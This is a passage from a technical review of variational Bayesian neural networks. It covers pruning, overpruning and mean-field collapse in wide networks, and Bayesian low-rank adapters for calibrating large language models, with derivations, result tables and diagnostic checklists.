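Total uncertainty rose after pruning, but the epistemic part fell slightly. This is expected, because a deleted weight has no spread and can no longer make predictions differ between sampled networks. A larger share of the pruned network's uncertainty is therefore attributed to the data rather than to a lack of training.

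The evidence comes from the same small test set of 104 images, and the unpruned network's error of 11.6% had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across weight draws, so a rise of four or five points in calibration error could be partly noise. The rise is also small next to the effect of the prior. With a Gaussian prior instead of the Laplace, the unpruned network had a total calibration error of 30.49%.

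*Neural Feature Governance* (2026) found a similar pattern on handwritten digits. Pruning whole units left accuracy high, but the network's confidence needed recalibrating afterwards.

### Networks that are sparse from the start

Pruning after training saves computation at prediction time but not during training, which is the larger cost for a variational network. Li, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Bayesian Neural Networks with Sparse Subspace Variational Inference*, avoid training a dense network at all. The user fixes the number of active weights, and the method picks that many at random. Training then alternates between two steps:

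1. Update the means and standard deviations of the active weights by ordinary variational training with a plain Gaussian prior.
2. Deactivate the active weights with the lowest scores, and activate the same number of inactive ones, choosing those for which the loss has the largest gradients.

A newly activated weight needs a starting standard deviation above zero. With the local reparameterisation trick, the noise in a unit's sum has standard deviation $\sqrt{\sum a_i^2\sigma_i^2}$, and the derivative of this with respect to one $\sigma_i$ is proportional to $\sigma_i$. If $\sigma_i$ starts at zero, its gradient is therefore zero and it stays there. Li and colleagues set the initial $\sigma_i$ to the average standard deviation of the active weights in the same layer.

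With an 18-layer network, they got the following results, averaged over three seeds.

| Dataset | Sparsity | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 95.13% | 0.004 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 94.58% | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 93.69% | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 78.20% | 0.0016 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 75.81% | 0.0017 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 95% | 73.83% | 0.0018 | 0.05 |

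Accuracy fell by up to 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 points on CIFAR-100, while the calibration error hardly changed. But the calibration errors for CIFAR-100 are too small to be ordinary ECEs, because sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE of several thousandths on 10,000 test images. The calculation probably averaged over all 100 labels, most of which get a probability close to zero. The values can still show a trend within the table, but they are not comparable with the ECEs of 0.02 for IVON and 0.11 for SGD on the same dataset.

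Because the zeros are scattered, the saving in time is likely to be smaller than the saving in operations.

Li and colleagues compared six removal scores and recommend the signal-to-noise ratio of $|w|$, the weight's absolute value, over that of $w$ itself. But the two scores rank Gaussian weights in the same order. The recommended score depends only on $|\mu|/\sigma$, the signal-to-noise ratio of $w$, and rises with it, from 1.32 when the ratio is 0 to 1.46 when it is 1 and 5.0 when it is 5. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights therefore removes the same ones under either score, so any difference in accuracy between the two must come from chance or rounding. This doesn't affect the comparison with the other scores, such as the plain mean.

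In *Sparse Bayesian Networks*, Abboud, Lombaert and Kadoury use "sparse" in a different sense. They keep all the weights but give only 1% of them a distribution. They train an ordinary network, pick the weights with the largest gradients, and train standard deviations for those alone. On chest X-rays, skin lesions and lung scans, this did about as well as an ensemble of five networks, with 80% fewer parameters. It also outperformed a fully Bayesian network, scoring 0.80 against 0.67 for overlap with the true outlines of lung nodules.

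The fully Bayesian network converged slowly and was trained for the same 50 passes through the data, so the comparison reflects training cost more than what full distributions can achieve. The selection rule also misses weights from features that never varied in training. These weights have zero gradients, so they never get a distribution, and nothing widens the predictions when such a feature appears. Abboud and colleagues treat lower entropy as better, which is only true on inputs the network gets right.

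### Retesting a pruned network

Pruning by signal-to-noise ratio deletes the weights that respond to unfamiliar inputs, so a good result on clean data is not enough. For example, with a Gaussian prior, the weights for pixels that are dark in every training image have a ratio near zero. They are removed first, and the pruned network no longer responds to those pixels when noise lights them up.

That should make the pruned network more accurate on noisy images, and Arnstad and colleagues found that their sparse networks can be more robust to input noise than dense ones. But it also removes the disagreement that would have flagged the image as unusual, so a retest has to measure both effects. The earlier protocol for familiar data still applies, including its validation data, metrics and five training runs per method. Retesting a pruned network also requires the following steps.

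1. Choose the removal rule and the cut-off on the validation data too. Report the cut-off as a signal-to-noise ratio, with the share of weights deleted in each layer.
2. Keep the dense network for comparison, and build three controls at the same sparsity: the same network pruned by magnitude, the same network with random deletions in the same proportion per layer, and an ordinary network pruned by magnitude and then temperature-scaled. If the ordinary one does as well on every measure below, the variational training has bought nothing.
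3. On clean data, score the dense and pruned networks with the same number of weight draws. Retrain or fine-tune only if the deployed network will get the same treatment.
4. Break these results down by class and by any group that matters in use, and count the inputs whose predicted label changed. Between 95% and 98% sparsity, Blundell and colleagues' network made ten more mistakes on 10,000 digits. If a rare class had 100 test images and all ten mistakes fell there, its accuracy would drop by ten points while the overall error rose by 0.1.
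5. Refit the output temperature on validation data after pruning, and report the scores before and after. An old temperature belongs to the dense network, whose confidence was different.
6. Repeat the measurements on corrupted inputs at several strengths and on at least one natural shift, such as images from a new hospital or telescope. Use the temperature from the clean validation data, since in deployment nobody will have labels for the shifted inputs.
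7. Test foreign inputs, including some that resemble the training data. Compute the AUROC separately for the total uncertainty and its epistemic part, because pruning can raise one while lowering the other.
8. Reject a sparsity level if any measure gets worse by more than the dense network varies between training runs, and go back to the highest level that passes.

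## Telling redundant weights from overpruning

Redundant weights are weights that a network can lose without fitting or predicting worse. In overpruning, variational training silences units that would have improved the fit. Either way, the unit ends up with an outgoing weight near zero and looks safe to delete. Retesting the pruned network against the dense network it came from can't distinguish the two cases, because deleting units that training has already silenced changes nothing, even if the network needed them.

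### Thirty-nine silent units

Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, argued that variational sparsity is largely a fault of the approximation. They trained tanh networks with one hidden layer of 50 units on six small regression datasets, using three families of Gaussian weight distributions. The first has standard deviations fixed in advance, the second is the usual mean-field Gaussian, and the third adds correlations within each layer. Each family contains the one before it, so under the same prior the richer families can always score at least as well on the variational objective, but their predictions did not improve accordingly. The table gives the average log-likelihood per test example, where higher is better, with its standard error.

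| Dataset | Fixed variances | Mean-field | Correlated within layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | −2.54 ± 0.07 | −2.62 ± 0.06 | −2.89 ± 0.03 |
| Concrete | −3.07 ± 0.03 | −3.00 ± 0.03 | −3.24 ± 0.01 |
| Energy | −0.58 ± 0.03 | −0.57 ± 0.04 | −1.16 ± 0.03 |
| Power | −2.78 ± 0.01 | −2.79 ± 0.01 | −2.83 ± 0.01 |
| Wine | −0.95 ± 0.02 | −0.97 ± 0.01 | −0.98 ± 0.01 |
| Yacht | −0.70 ± 0.08 | −1.00 ± 0.10 | −2.26 ± 0.02 |

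Fixed variances beat the mean-field Gaussian on four datasets, but only the gap on yacht is clearly larger than the standard errors. The correlated family did worst everywhere. This may be partly because Trippe and Turner couldn't use the local reparameterisation trick for it, which made its gradients noisier.

The weights are stronger evidence. In the Boston network, 39 of the 50 units had an outgoing weight concentrated near zero and incoming weights distributed exactly like the prior. Although the objective improved throughout training, the negative log-likelihood of the averaged predictions fell at first and then rose slightly on both the training and test data. The rise on the training data means the network was underfitting, since overfitting would have caused a rise only on the test data.

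Poor optimisation could have caused this, so Trippe and Turner ran a test that removed most of that risk. They drew the weights of a 50-unit network from the prior, used that network to generate 5, 25 or 100 data points, and started training with the means at the true weights and small standard deviations. Many units still stopped contributing to the output as the standard deviations grew, though fewer did with more data. The functions sampled from the trained network were flat apart from a few steps, always in the same places. Five data points give almost no information about most of the outgoing weights, yet the approximate posterior for those weights was tightly concentrated around zero after training.

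### Why silencing a unit lowers the cost

A hidden unit contributes $v\tanh(\sum_i w_i x_i)$ to the output, where $v$ is its outgoing weight and the $w_i$ are its incoming weights. If $v = 0$, the incoming weights have no effect on the predictions. The data then carry no information about them, and Bayes' rule gives back the prior:

$$p(w_i \mid v = 0, D) = p(w_i)$$

During training, all the incoming weights can therefore return to the prior, where their KL divergence is zero. This greatly reduces the KL term because a unit usually has many incoming weights and few outgoing ones.

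The Boston data have 13 inputs. Suppose every prior has a standard deviation of 1, and an active unit has incoming weights with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, and an outgoing weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The incoming weights add 16.3 nats to the KL penalty and the outgoing weight adds 1.9, for a total of 18.2. If training turns the unit off, the incoming weights add nothing, and an outgoing weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 adds 4.1 nats. The objective improves by 14.1 nats, minus the unit's contribution to the fit. With 500 training examples, training keeps the unit only if it improves the fit by more than 0.028 nats per example. With 5,000 examples the threshold is about a tenth of that, which agrees with the weaker pruning in the larger simulated datasets.

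The outgoing weight has to be narrow as well as centred on zero, because a unit with random incoming weights produces a random signal. If the 39 silent units had outgoing weights with a standard deviation of 1 and typical signals of size 0.6, they would add noise with a standard deviation of about 3.7 to every prediction. The exact posterior can keep such weights wide, because correlations between them make their errors cancel at the training points. A mean-field Gaussian treats the weights as independent, so their errors can't cancel, and it reduces the noise by silencing units instead. It can't do this with fixed variances, because the incoming weights can't widen and the outgoing weight can't narrow.

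Trippe and Turner suggested that overpruning explains why Blundell and colleagues could delete 98% of their network's weights, and why so many of the dropout rates that Molchanov and colleagues trained drifted to 1. They called the behaviour "a shortcoming of variational inference rather than a feature". The pruned networks' accuracy can't show whether overpruning occurred, because deleting a silent unit does no harm even if the network would have been more accurate with that unit active. The useful comparison is with a network of the same starting size in which training silenced no units.

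### Very wide networks ignore the data

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that the problem becomes total in the limit of infinite width. The best mean-field Gaussian then makes the same predictions as the prior, as if there were no training data. The exact posterior of the same network still fits the data in this limit. Their theorem assumes the following:

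- The network is fully connected, with any fixed number of hidden layers, and every weight has a standard Gaussian prior. Each layer's output is divided by the square root of the width, so that the prior over functions stays stable as the network grows.
- The activation function is odd, meaning that $\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$, and has a bounded slope. Tanh qualifies, and a more general version covers the sigmoid.
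- The outputs have Gaussian noise of constant size, and the dataset stays fixed as the width grows.
- The distribution is the optimum of the standard objective, with a KL weight of 1.

The core of the proof is short for a network with one hidden layer, one input and no offsets:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\phi(w_m x)$$

If $w_m$ has mean zero, an odd activation averages to zero. Otherwise, for an activation that never changes faster than its input, the average at $x = 1$ is at most the size of the mean of $w_m$. Writing $\mu_{v,m}$ and $\mu_{w,m}$ for the means,

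$$|\mathbb{E}f(1)| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_m |\mu_{v,m}||\mu_{w,m}| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_m \frac{\mu_{v,m}^2+\mu_{w,m}^2}{2} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\sqrt M}$$

An average prediction of 1 therefore requires a KL divergence of at least $\sqrt M$ nats, however much each unit contributes. That is 10 nats for 100 units and 1,000 nats for a million.

The possible improvement in fit does not grow with the width. If the weights stay at the prior, the KL divergence from the prior is zero, so the best variational distribution can't have a KL divergence greater than its improvement in fit over the prior. For two data points with values −1 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, that improvement is at most 200 nats. With 4 million units, the average prediction at $x = 1$ can then be at most 0.1, although it should be close to 1.

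In practice, collapse happens at much smaller widths. On two points with these values, Coker and colleagues found predictions within about 0.01 of the prior mean at widths above 1,000. The bound includes only the KL penalty for moving the means, but a network that fits the data also has to reduce its noise. With linear units, cutting the standard deviation of the prediction from 1 to 0.1 adds about 1.4 nats per unit to the penalty, or 1,400 nats for 1,000 units.

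*Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2021), an earlier workshop version, tested widths from 125 to 32,000 on small datasets, including 27 winning times from Olympic marathons. Starting from very small variances or from means that already fitted the data made little difference.

The theorem's guarantee holds only when $M$ is large compared with $N^{L+1}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $L$ the number of hidden layers. With 50,000 examples and one hidden layer, $M$ would have to be large compared with 2.5 billion units, far more than ordinary networks have. For classification, Coker and colleagues proved only that the mean and variance of the network's outputs converge to the prior's.

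The result also fails for ReLU, which passes positive inputs through and sets negative ones to zero. Its average under the prior isn't zero and depends on the input. Shifting every outgoing weight's mean by $1/\sqrt M$ therefore makes the average prediction vary with the input, and adds only half a nat to the KL divergence in total, whatever the width $M$. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset that very wide ReLU networks can fit in this way. On the two-point dataset, however, a wide ReLU network still ended up close to the prior, and in all their real and synthetic tests the fit got worse as width increased.

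### Symmetries in the likelihood

Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, traced the collapse to changes in the weights that leave the likelihood unchanged. In their simplest model, each observation is the average of $K$ weights plus noise. Changing the weights without changing their sum does not affect the fit, so the data constrain only one direction out of $K$. They scale the prior so that the prediction's prior variance does not depend on $K$. With that variance and the noise variance both set to 1, and ten observations, their formulas give the following:

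| Number of weights | Exact variance of the prediction | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

The mean-field variance is what one would get from $10/K$ observations instead of ten. A mean-field Gaussian in which each weight has variance $K/11$ has the right predictive variance, but its KL term is higher than that of a distribution that includes the symmetry, by 0.74 nats for every weight beyond the first. Kurle and colleagues call this difference the invariance gap. If all ten observations equal 1, the largest possible gain in fit over the prior is 10 nats, and with 15 weights the gap is already larger. The gap is zero at the prior, so returning there improves the objective.

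Swapping two hidden units along with their weights also leaves a network's function unchanged, and with tanh so does flipping the signs of all of a unit's weights. A layer of 50 tanh units therefore has $50! \times 2^{50}$ equivalent weight settings. If these are well separated, a Gaussian that covers only one of them has a KL divergence from the posterior about 183 nats larger than if it covered them all. Silent units are interchangeable, so silencing 39 units reduces that to about 49 nats.

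The work on deep networks and gaps in the data showed that a good mean-field solution can exist, and this account explains how that solution can fail to score best. It explains wrong average predictions less completely. Odgers and colleagues prove that in a linear model the best mean-field Gaussian has exactly the right mean, so only the variance collapses. Kurle and colleagues showed that an objective corrected for the gap recovers the exact posterior of their linear model, but they had no efficient way to compute the correction for a layered network.

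### The evidence for real redundancy

Large networks contain many unnecessary weights. Magnitude pruning removed 80% of the weights from ordinary image classifiers, trained without variational methods, with almost no loss of accuracy. High sparsity in a variational network is therefore not proof of overpruning.

Weights that match the prior are not proof of overpruning. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, drew up to 10 million posterior samples from small networks using methods that make no mean-field assumption. As the networks grew, the distributions of individual weights became more like the prior, especially in the middle layers, but the networks still fitted the data.

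The simplest example is a linear network with one input, $M$ hidden units and one output, which has learned a slope $\beta$. Each weight has mean zero and nearly the prior's variance, so the network looks as if it has learned nothing. But each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have a covariance of $\beta/M$, and these covariances add up to the whole slope. With 100 units and a slope of 1, each covariance is only 0.01. A mean-field Gaussian has no covariances, so its slope has to come from the means, and in the wide-network theorem the penalty on those means becomes too large.

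Kobialka and colleagues also looked for groups of units whose signals could cancel. If some combination of signals is constant over the training data, the outgoing weights can move along that combination without changing the fit, as long as the output's offset is adjusted to match. Such combinations became more common as the networks grew and appeared in nearly every posterior sample.

### Why IVON fits large networks

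IVON is the strongest practical counterexample, since it matches or beats ordinary optimisers on most of the image tests described earlier. Shen and colleagues found that its training loss on GPT-2-style language models also matched or beat Adam's, so it was not underfitting. A reduced KL weight doesn't explain this, because they kept the weight at about 1 except when fine-tuning on very small datasets.

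The starting variance is a better candidate. As the earlier calculation showed, IVON is slow to widen the distribution of a weight that the data don't constrain. With the settings of the CIFAR-10 tests, such a weight would end training at a standard deviation of about 0.017, an eighteenth of the prior's. Silencing a unit improves the variational objective because its incoming weights can return to the prior, and in these tests they therefore had no time to do so.

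Training seems to have stopped far from the optimum of IVON's stated objective. A standard deviation of 0.017 adds 2.4 nats of KL per weight, or about 650,000 nats for the network's 272,000 weights. Weights that the data constrain would typically have smaller standard deviations and add more. A nearly empty network that gives every label a probability of 10% for every image has a training loss of only 115,000 nats and very little KL. By this estimate, it would score much better on the objective than the accurate network that IVON found.

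The runs with wider starting distributions fit this explanation. The widest start produced the network described earlier, which gave every label a probability of about 10%. With the next widest start, accuracy varied so much between seeds that probably only some runs collapsed.

A small starting variance doesn't prevent overpruning by itself. Trippe and Turner started their standard deviations at 0.0001 and still found 39 silent units. IVON may have avoided this because its variances grew slowly during training, while theirs could grow freely. Training IVON for ten times as long and watching the training loss would test this. If this explanation is right, IVON avoids overpruning, but its standard deviations partly reflect the starting value and the length of training.

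### Diagnostics

1. **Count the units whose incoming weights match the prior.** Compute the average KL cost of each unit's incoming weights. A weight whose standard deviation is 10% below the prior's and whose mean is a tenth of the prior's standard deviation costs about 0.015 nats, which is a reasonable cut-off. Then check the outgoing weights. If they are narrow and centred on zero, training has silenced the unit. If they match the prior too, the layer may have collapsed. With IVON, compare the standard deviations with their starting values as well, because unused weights may not have had time to reach the prior. The count identifies silent units but can't show whether the network needed them.
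2. **Vary the width and the prior variance.** Double the width several times, and divide the prior variance of the outgoing weights by the same factor so that the prior over functions stays the same. If the extra units are redundant, the training fit should hold steady or improve. If it worsens, the approximation is probably at fault, since the exact posterior's fit shouldn't deteriorate like this. Of the networks described earlier, the Gaussian-prior one lost accuracy on CIFAR-100 as its layers widened, which is a bad sign, while the weighted horseshoe one kept its accuracy on digits. Next, change the prior variance at a fixed width. If the number of silent units changes a lot while the data stay the same, the count says more about the prior than about the task.
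3. **Follow the likelihood on the training data.** Plot the negative log-likelihood of the averaged predictions separately from the KL term. If it rises while the full objective improves, training is giving up fit to reduce the KL cost. Starting from the weights of a trained ordinary network makes this easy to see, because the fit begins high and any later loss comes from variational training.
4. **Compare with a fixed-variance fit.** Train the same network with one fixed standard deviation for all the weights, chosen on validation data, and learn only the means. If this network predicts better on both the training and test data, learning the variances did harm. Repeat the comparison over several data splits, since most of the gaps in Trippe and Turner's table were within the noise.
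5. **Sample functions where data are scarce.** Leave out a range of inputs, train on the rest, and plot the predictions from 20 or more draws of the weights across the gap. Draws that share the same few steps, or barely differ in the gap, suggest that too few units are active. Draws that vary as much at the training points as they do under the prior suggest collapse. On a small problem, run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same network as a reference. On a larger one, a deep ensemble gives a rougher comparison, and if its members disagree in the gap while the variational draws agree, don't rely on the variational network's confidence there.

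## Variational weights in large language models

Large language models are hard to train variationally. They have billions of weights, so learning a distribution over every weight takes a lot of memory and compute. People also usually adapt them with a few hundred or a few thousand examples, so the KL term pulls the weight distributions strongly towards the prior.

### Training every weight from scratch

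IVON makes it practical to learn a full distribution over the weights during training, at least for models of moderate size. Shen and colleagues trained three models with OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 architecture on 49.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token and is usually scored by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 13 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 13.

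| Weights | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

For the largest model, the gain is about 0.03 nats per token, so the correct token got about 3% more probability on average. The gain grew with model size, so these results show no sign of the collapse that theory predicts for extremely wide mean-field networks. The comparison may favour IVON slightly, because the team tuned IVON's settings on a smaller model but took AdamW's from earlier work.

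Averaging predictions over draws of the weights lowered the perplexity further, but only with more than 8 draws, which requires at least 9 passes through the model per token.

Results were less clear for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower task. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned all 440 million weights of a text classifier, DeBERTaV3, on eight tasks. IVON's mean weights beat the team's own AdamW runs on six. However, other researchers had published AdamW results for the same model that were at least as good as IVON's on all eight, though the team couldn't reproduce them.

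### Where the distribution goes instead

A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and storing a standard deviation for each weight doubles that. Sampling all the weights once requires 8 billion random numbers. Most users start from weights that someone else trained as single values, so they have no learned distribution over the weights.

The common compromise is to freeze the existing weights and train a small addition. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with

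$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $A$ has few rows and $B$ has equally few columns. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers beside 16.8 million frozen ones. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Variational methods put the distribution on the adapter, and every draw shares the frozen weights.

Giving a distribution only to the last layer takes less computation. *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization* (2025) learns a single value for each adapter weight and a distribution over the output layer, which it can update with exact formulas. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) does the same but changes the adapters, because ordinary ones tend to use fewer directions than their rank allows, which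 makes the last layer's uncertainty estimates worse.

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) found no regime in which restricting a Bayesian approximation to the last layer made the model fit worse. That analysis covers networks with random starting weights and an approximation that isn't variational. A last-layer distribution can't recover information that the earlier layers have lost, which was the problem with the satellite-image ensembles described earlier.

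### Gaussian adapters

*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives each entry of $A$ its own Gaussian and keeps $B$ deterministic. If $B$ were random too, noise would disturb the original model from the first step, because individual draws of $BA$ could be far from zero even though their average is zero.

Although the entries of $A$ are independent, each column of 4,096 weights in $W$ depends on the same eight random numbers, so its weights vary together. This restores some of the correlations that a mean-field Gaussian leaves out, though only within the column space of $B$.

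The KL term is the usual Gaussian formula for $A$ and doesn't involve $B$, because Wang and colleagues let the prior over $W$ depend on $B$, which training fits to the data. Multiplying a column of $B$ by ten and dividing the matching row of $A$ by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the KL term. Training can therefore set a prior width for each of the eight components, much as relevance determination does for individual weights.

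They also set each standard deviation to $\sigma = G^2$ and train $G$. At $\sigma = 0.0025$, the slope of the KL term with respect to $G$ is about −40, compared with about −1 for the parameter $\rho$ in Bayes by Backprop, so a small standard deviation grows faster.

BLoB has to rescale the KL term, as many variational methods do. It adapts 65 matrices, so $A$ has 2.13 million entries in total. If each had a standard deviation a tenth of the prior's, the KL penalty would be roughly 3.8 million nats. The smallest training set has 640 two-choice questions, on which pure guessing has a total loss of only 444 nats. Without rescaling, an adapter that did nothing would therefore score far better on the objective than one with such precise weights.

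Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, using six sets of short questions with two to five possible answers. The questions cover common sense, school science and the content of a given passage. The table gives averages over the six sets. The Laplace method trains an ordinary adapter, then fits a Gaussian around it using the curvature of the loss.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
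|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 77.7% | 0.181 | 1.53 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 77.3% | 0.193 | 1.48 |
| Bayes by Backprop on $A$ | 75.6% | 0.152 | 1.06 |
| Laplace | 76.8% | 0.118 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 78.7% | 0.121 | 0.69 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 77.6% | 0.051 | 0.53 |

BLoB cut calibration error by more than two thirds with almost no change in accuracy. Plain Bayes by Backprop did much worse, mostly because its accuracy was only 57% on the smallest set, where guessing gives 50%.

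The ensemble is a weak baseline. It has three members instead of the usual five, and it averages their raw scores instead of their probabilities, so a single overconfident member can dominate. For example, if one member gives an answer a probability of 99.9% and another gives it 10%, averaging the probabilities gives 55%, but averaging the scores gives 91%.

The ensemble did better on unfamiliar questions. Wang and colleagues trained on elementary science questions (OpenBookQA) and tested on two other sets of school science questions and on college chemistry and physics. BLoB and the ensemble each had the lower calibration error on two of the four sets.

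### Adapters trained with IVON

*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) replaced AdamW with IVON and gave both $A$ and $B$ a distribution. The table shows its results for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over the same six question sets and five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter, AdamW | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| Laplace | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
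| BLoB, mean weights | 80.1% | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean weights | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| IVON, 10 draws | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |

IVON was the most accurate method, but BLoB was better calibrated. Sampling lowered BLoB's accuracy by 1.7 points but hardly changed IVON's. The comparison did not include an ensemble.

For their IVON results, Cong and colleagues prune each adapter matrix after training by deleting the 10% of weights with the largest variance, regardless of their means. Deleting a small share improved calibration, and this rule kept accuracy and likelihood higher than random deletion at every level up to 50%. *A Bayesian Interpretation of Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024) also uses IVON's variances, but ranks the importance of adapter parameters by signal-to-noise ratio, the criterion supported by the earlier calculation of pruning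 damage. With either rule, pruning could make the model's uncertainty a weaker warning of unfamiliar inputs, as described earlier.

After training on elementary science, the plain adapter had an average ECE of 0.342 and an NLL of 2.16 on questions from five college subjects. IVON had an ECE of 0.120 and an NLL of 1.27, with about the same accuracy (42%). Giving each of the four options a probability of 25% would result in an NLL of 1.39, so IVON's probabilities were only slightly more informative than guessing. Most of the improvement came from lower confidence on questions the model could barely answer. That is a useful warning, but it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

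### A sparse adapter with 520 switches

In July 2026, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, moved the distribution from the adapter's weights to its components. Their method is called DALorRA. A rank-8 adapter is a sum of eight simple matrices, each a column of $B$ times a row of $A$, and DALorRA gives each one an on-off switch:

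$$W = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{8} z_j\, b_j a_j, \qquad z_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

Under the prior, the switches are independent and each is on with probability $p_0$. Training learns a probability $q_j$ for each switch and point estimates of $A$ and $B$. The KL term is the switch part of the spike-and-slab KL term given earlier, with $q_j$ in place of $\phi$ and $p_0$ in place of $\lambda$. It has no slab part because $A$ and $B$ have no prior. Each $q_j$ starts at $p_0$, and training uses a similar smooth approximation to the switches.

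With 65 adapted matrices, there are 520 switches. If $p_0$ is 0.5, their total KL divergence is at most about 360 nats, whereas that of Gaussian adapters can reach millions of nats. The prior is therefore much less able to shut the adapter down, but it also doesn't constrain $A$ and $B$ when a switch is on.

Each prediction averages ten draws of the switches. A draw removes some components from some matrices, and the next may restore them. The learned probabilities differed between layers, components and datasets, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many components stayed off permanently. The sparsity barely shrinks the model, because the whole adapter is only about 0.06% of the model's weights.

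The table gives accuracy, then ECE, for Llama-3.1-8B. The last four rows show adapters trained on OpenBookQA and tested on other question sets.

| Test questions | Plain adapter | Ensemble | BLoB | DALorRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six familiar sets, average | 85.1% / 0.121 | 85.8% / 0.102 | 84.5% / 0.047 | 85.1% / 0.041 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 81.5% / 0.145 | 79.6% / 0.114 | 78.7% / 0.070 | 81.6% / 0.062 |
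| ARC-Easy, school science | 86.8% / 0.108 | 86.6% / 0.072 | 86.6% / 0.051 | 86.6% / 0.038 |
| College chemistry | 45.8% / 0.325 | 49.7% / 0.189 | 43.8% / 0.148 | 50.0% / 0.146 |
| College physics | 42.4% / 0.384 | 44.4% / 0.268 | 47.0% / 0.123 | 47.2% / 0.155 |

Calibration remained good under the mild shift to other school science questions. On the college questions, the calibration error was several times larger than on familiar ones, though less than half that of the plain adapter. The chemistry and physics sets have only about 100 questions each, so chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.09. The results show that the plain adapter was badly overconfident, but they are too noisy to rank DALorRA against BLoB.

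Two further tests by Zhang and colleagues help explain the gain. In the first, they switched off a fixed number of random components at each training step. Calibration and accuracy were worse overall than with learned probabilities, and the best number to switch off varied between datasets. In the second, they replaced each switch with its learned probability, which needs only one pass per answer. This gave an average ECE of 0.074 on the six familiar datasets, so more than half of the improvement over the plain adapter came without averaging over draws.

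DALorRA trained in 46% to 72% of the plain adapter's time, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to sparsity. An implementation difference seems more likely, since the frozen weights account for nearly all the computation. DALorRA took about four to eight times as long as a plain adapter to answer questions.

### A non-Bayesian method on the same task

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that models are best calibrated early in fine-tuning, and that later steps add little accuracy but much more confidence. Their method, EUA-Cal, uses this finding.

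1. Save the original model, or a copy after 5 to 15 steps of fine-tuning, as a fixed reference.
2. Record its probabilities for every training question.
3. Average its internal features for each answer label, giving more weight to examples where it gave the right answer a high probability. Turn each question's similarity to these averages into a second set of probabilities.
4. Fine-tune with the usual loss plus two penalties for departing from the two sets of probabilities.

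The result is a single network with no distribution over its weights. Xie et al. and Zhang et al. both tested Llama-3.1-8B on the two ARC sets, and their plain adapters had similar calibration errors.

| Method | Passes per answer | ECE, ARC-Challenge | ECE, ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | 0.164 | 0.070 |
| DALorRA, 10 draws | 10 | 0.056 | 0.029 |
| DALorRA, one pass | 1 | 0.111 | 0.046 |
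| Plain adapter (Xie and colleagues) | 1 | 0.174 | 0.068 |
| EUA-Cal | 1 | 0.038 | 0.034 |

With ten draws, DALorRA is about level with EUA-Cal, but with one pass EUA-Cal is well ahead on the harder set. The comparison is indirect because Zhang and colleagues tested on 299 ARC-Challenge questions and Xie and colleagues tested on 1,172, and the two groups used different numbers of bins.

EUA-Cal also improved calibration under distribution shift. When Xie and colleagues trained the older Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy and tested it on ARC-Challenge, EUA-Cal reduced the ECE from 0.183 to 0.093, though accuracy dropped by two points. On common-sense questions, the ECE fell from 0.254 to 0.125. DALorRA achieved roughly the same proportional reductions on shifted school questions.

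Even simpler methods may be enough for familiar questions. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give the right answer a probability slightly below 100%, had a lower ECE than EUA-Cal on ARC-Easy (0.030). None of the four adapter studies compares its method with temperature scaling.

The multiple-choice tests score only the averaged probabilities, so they don't show whether the disagreement between a variational adapter's weight samples is useful on its own.

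### What the uncertainty covers

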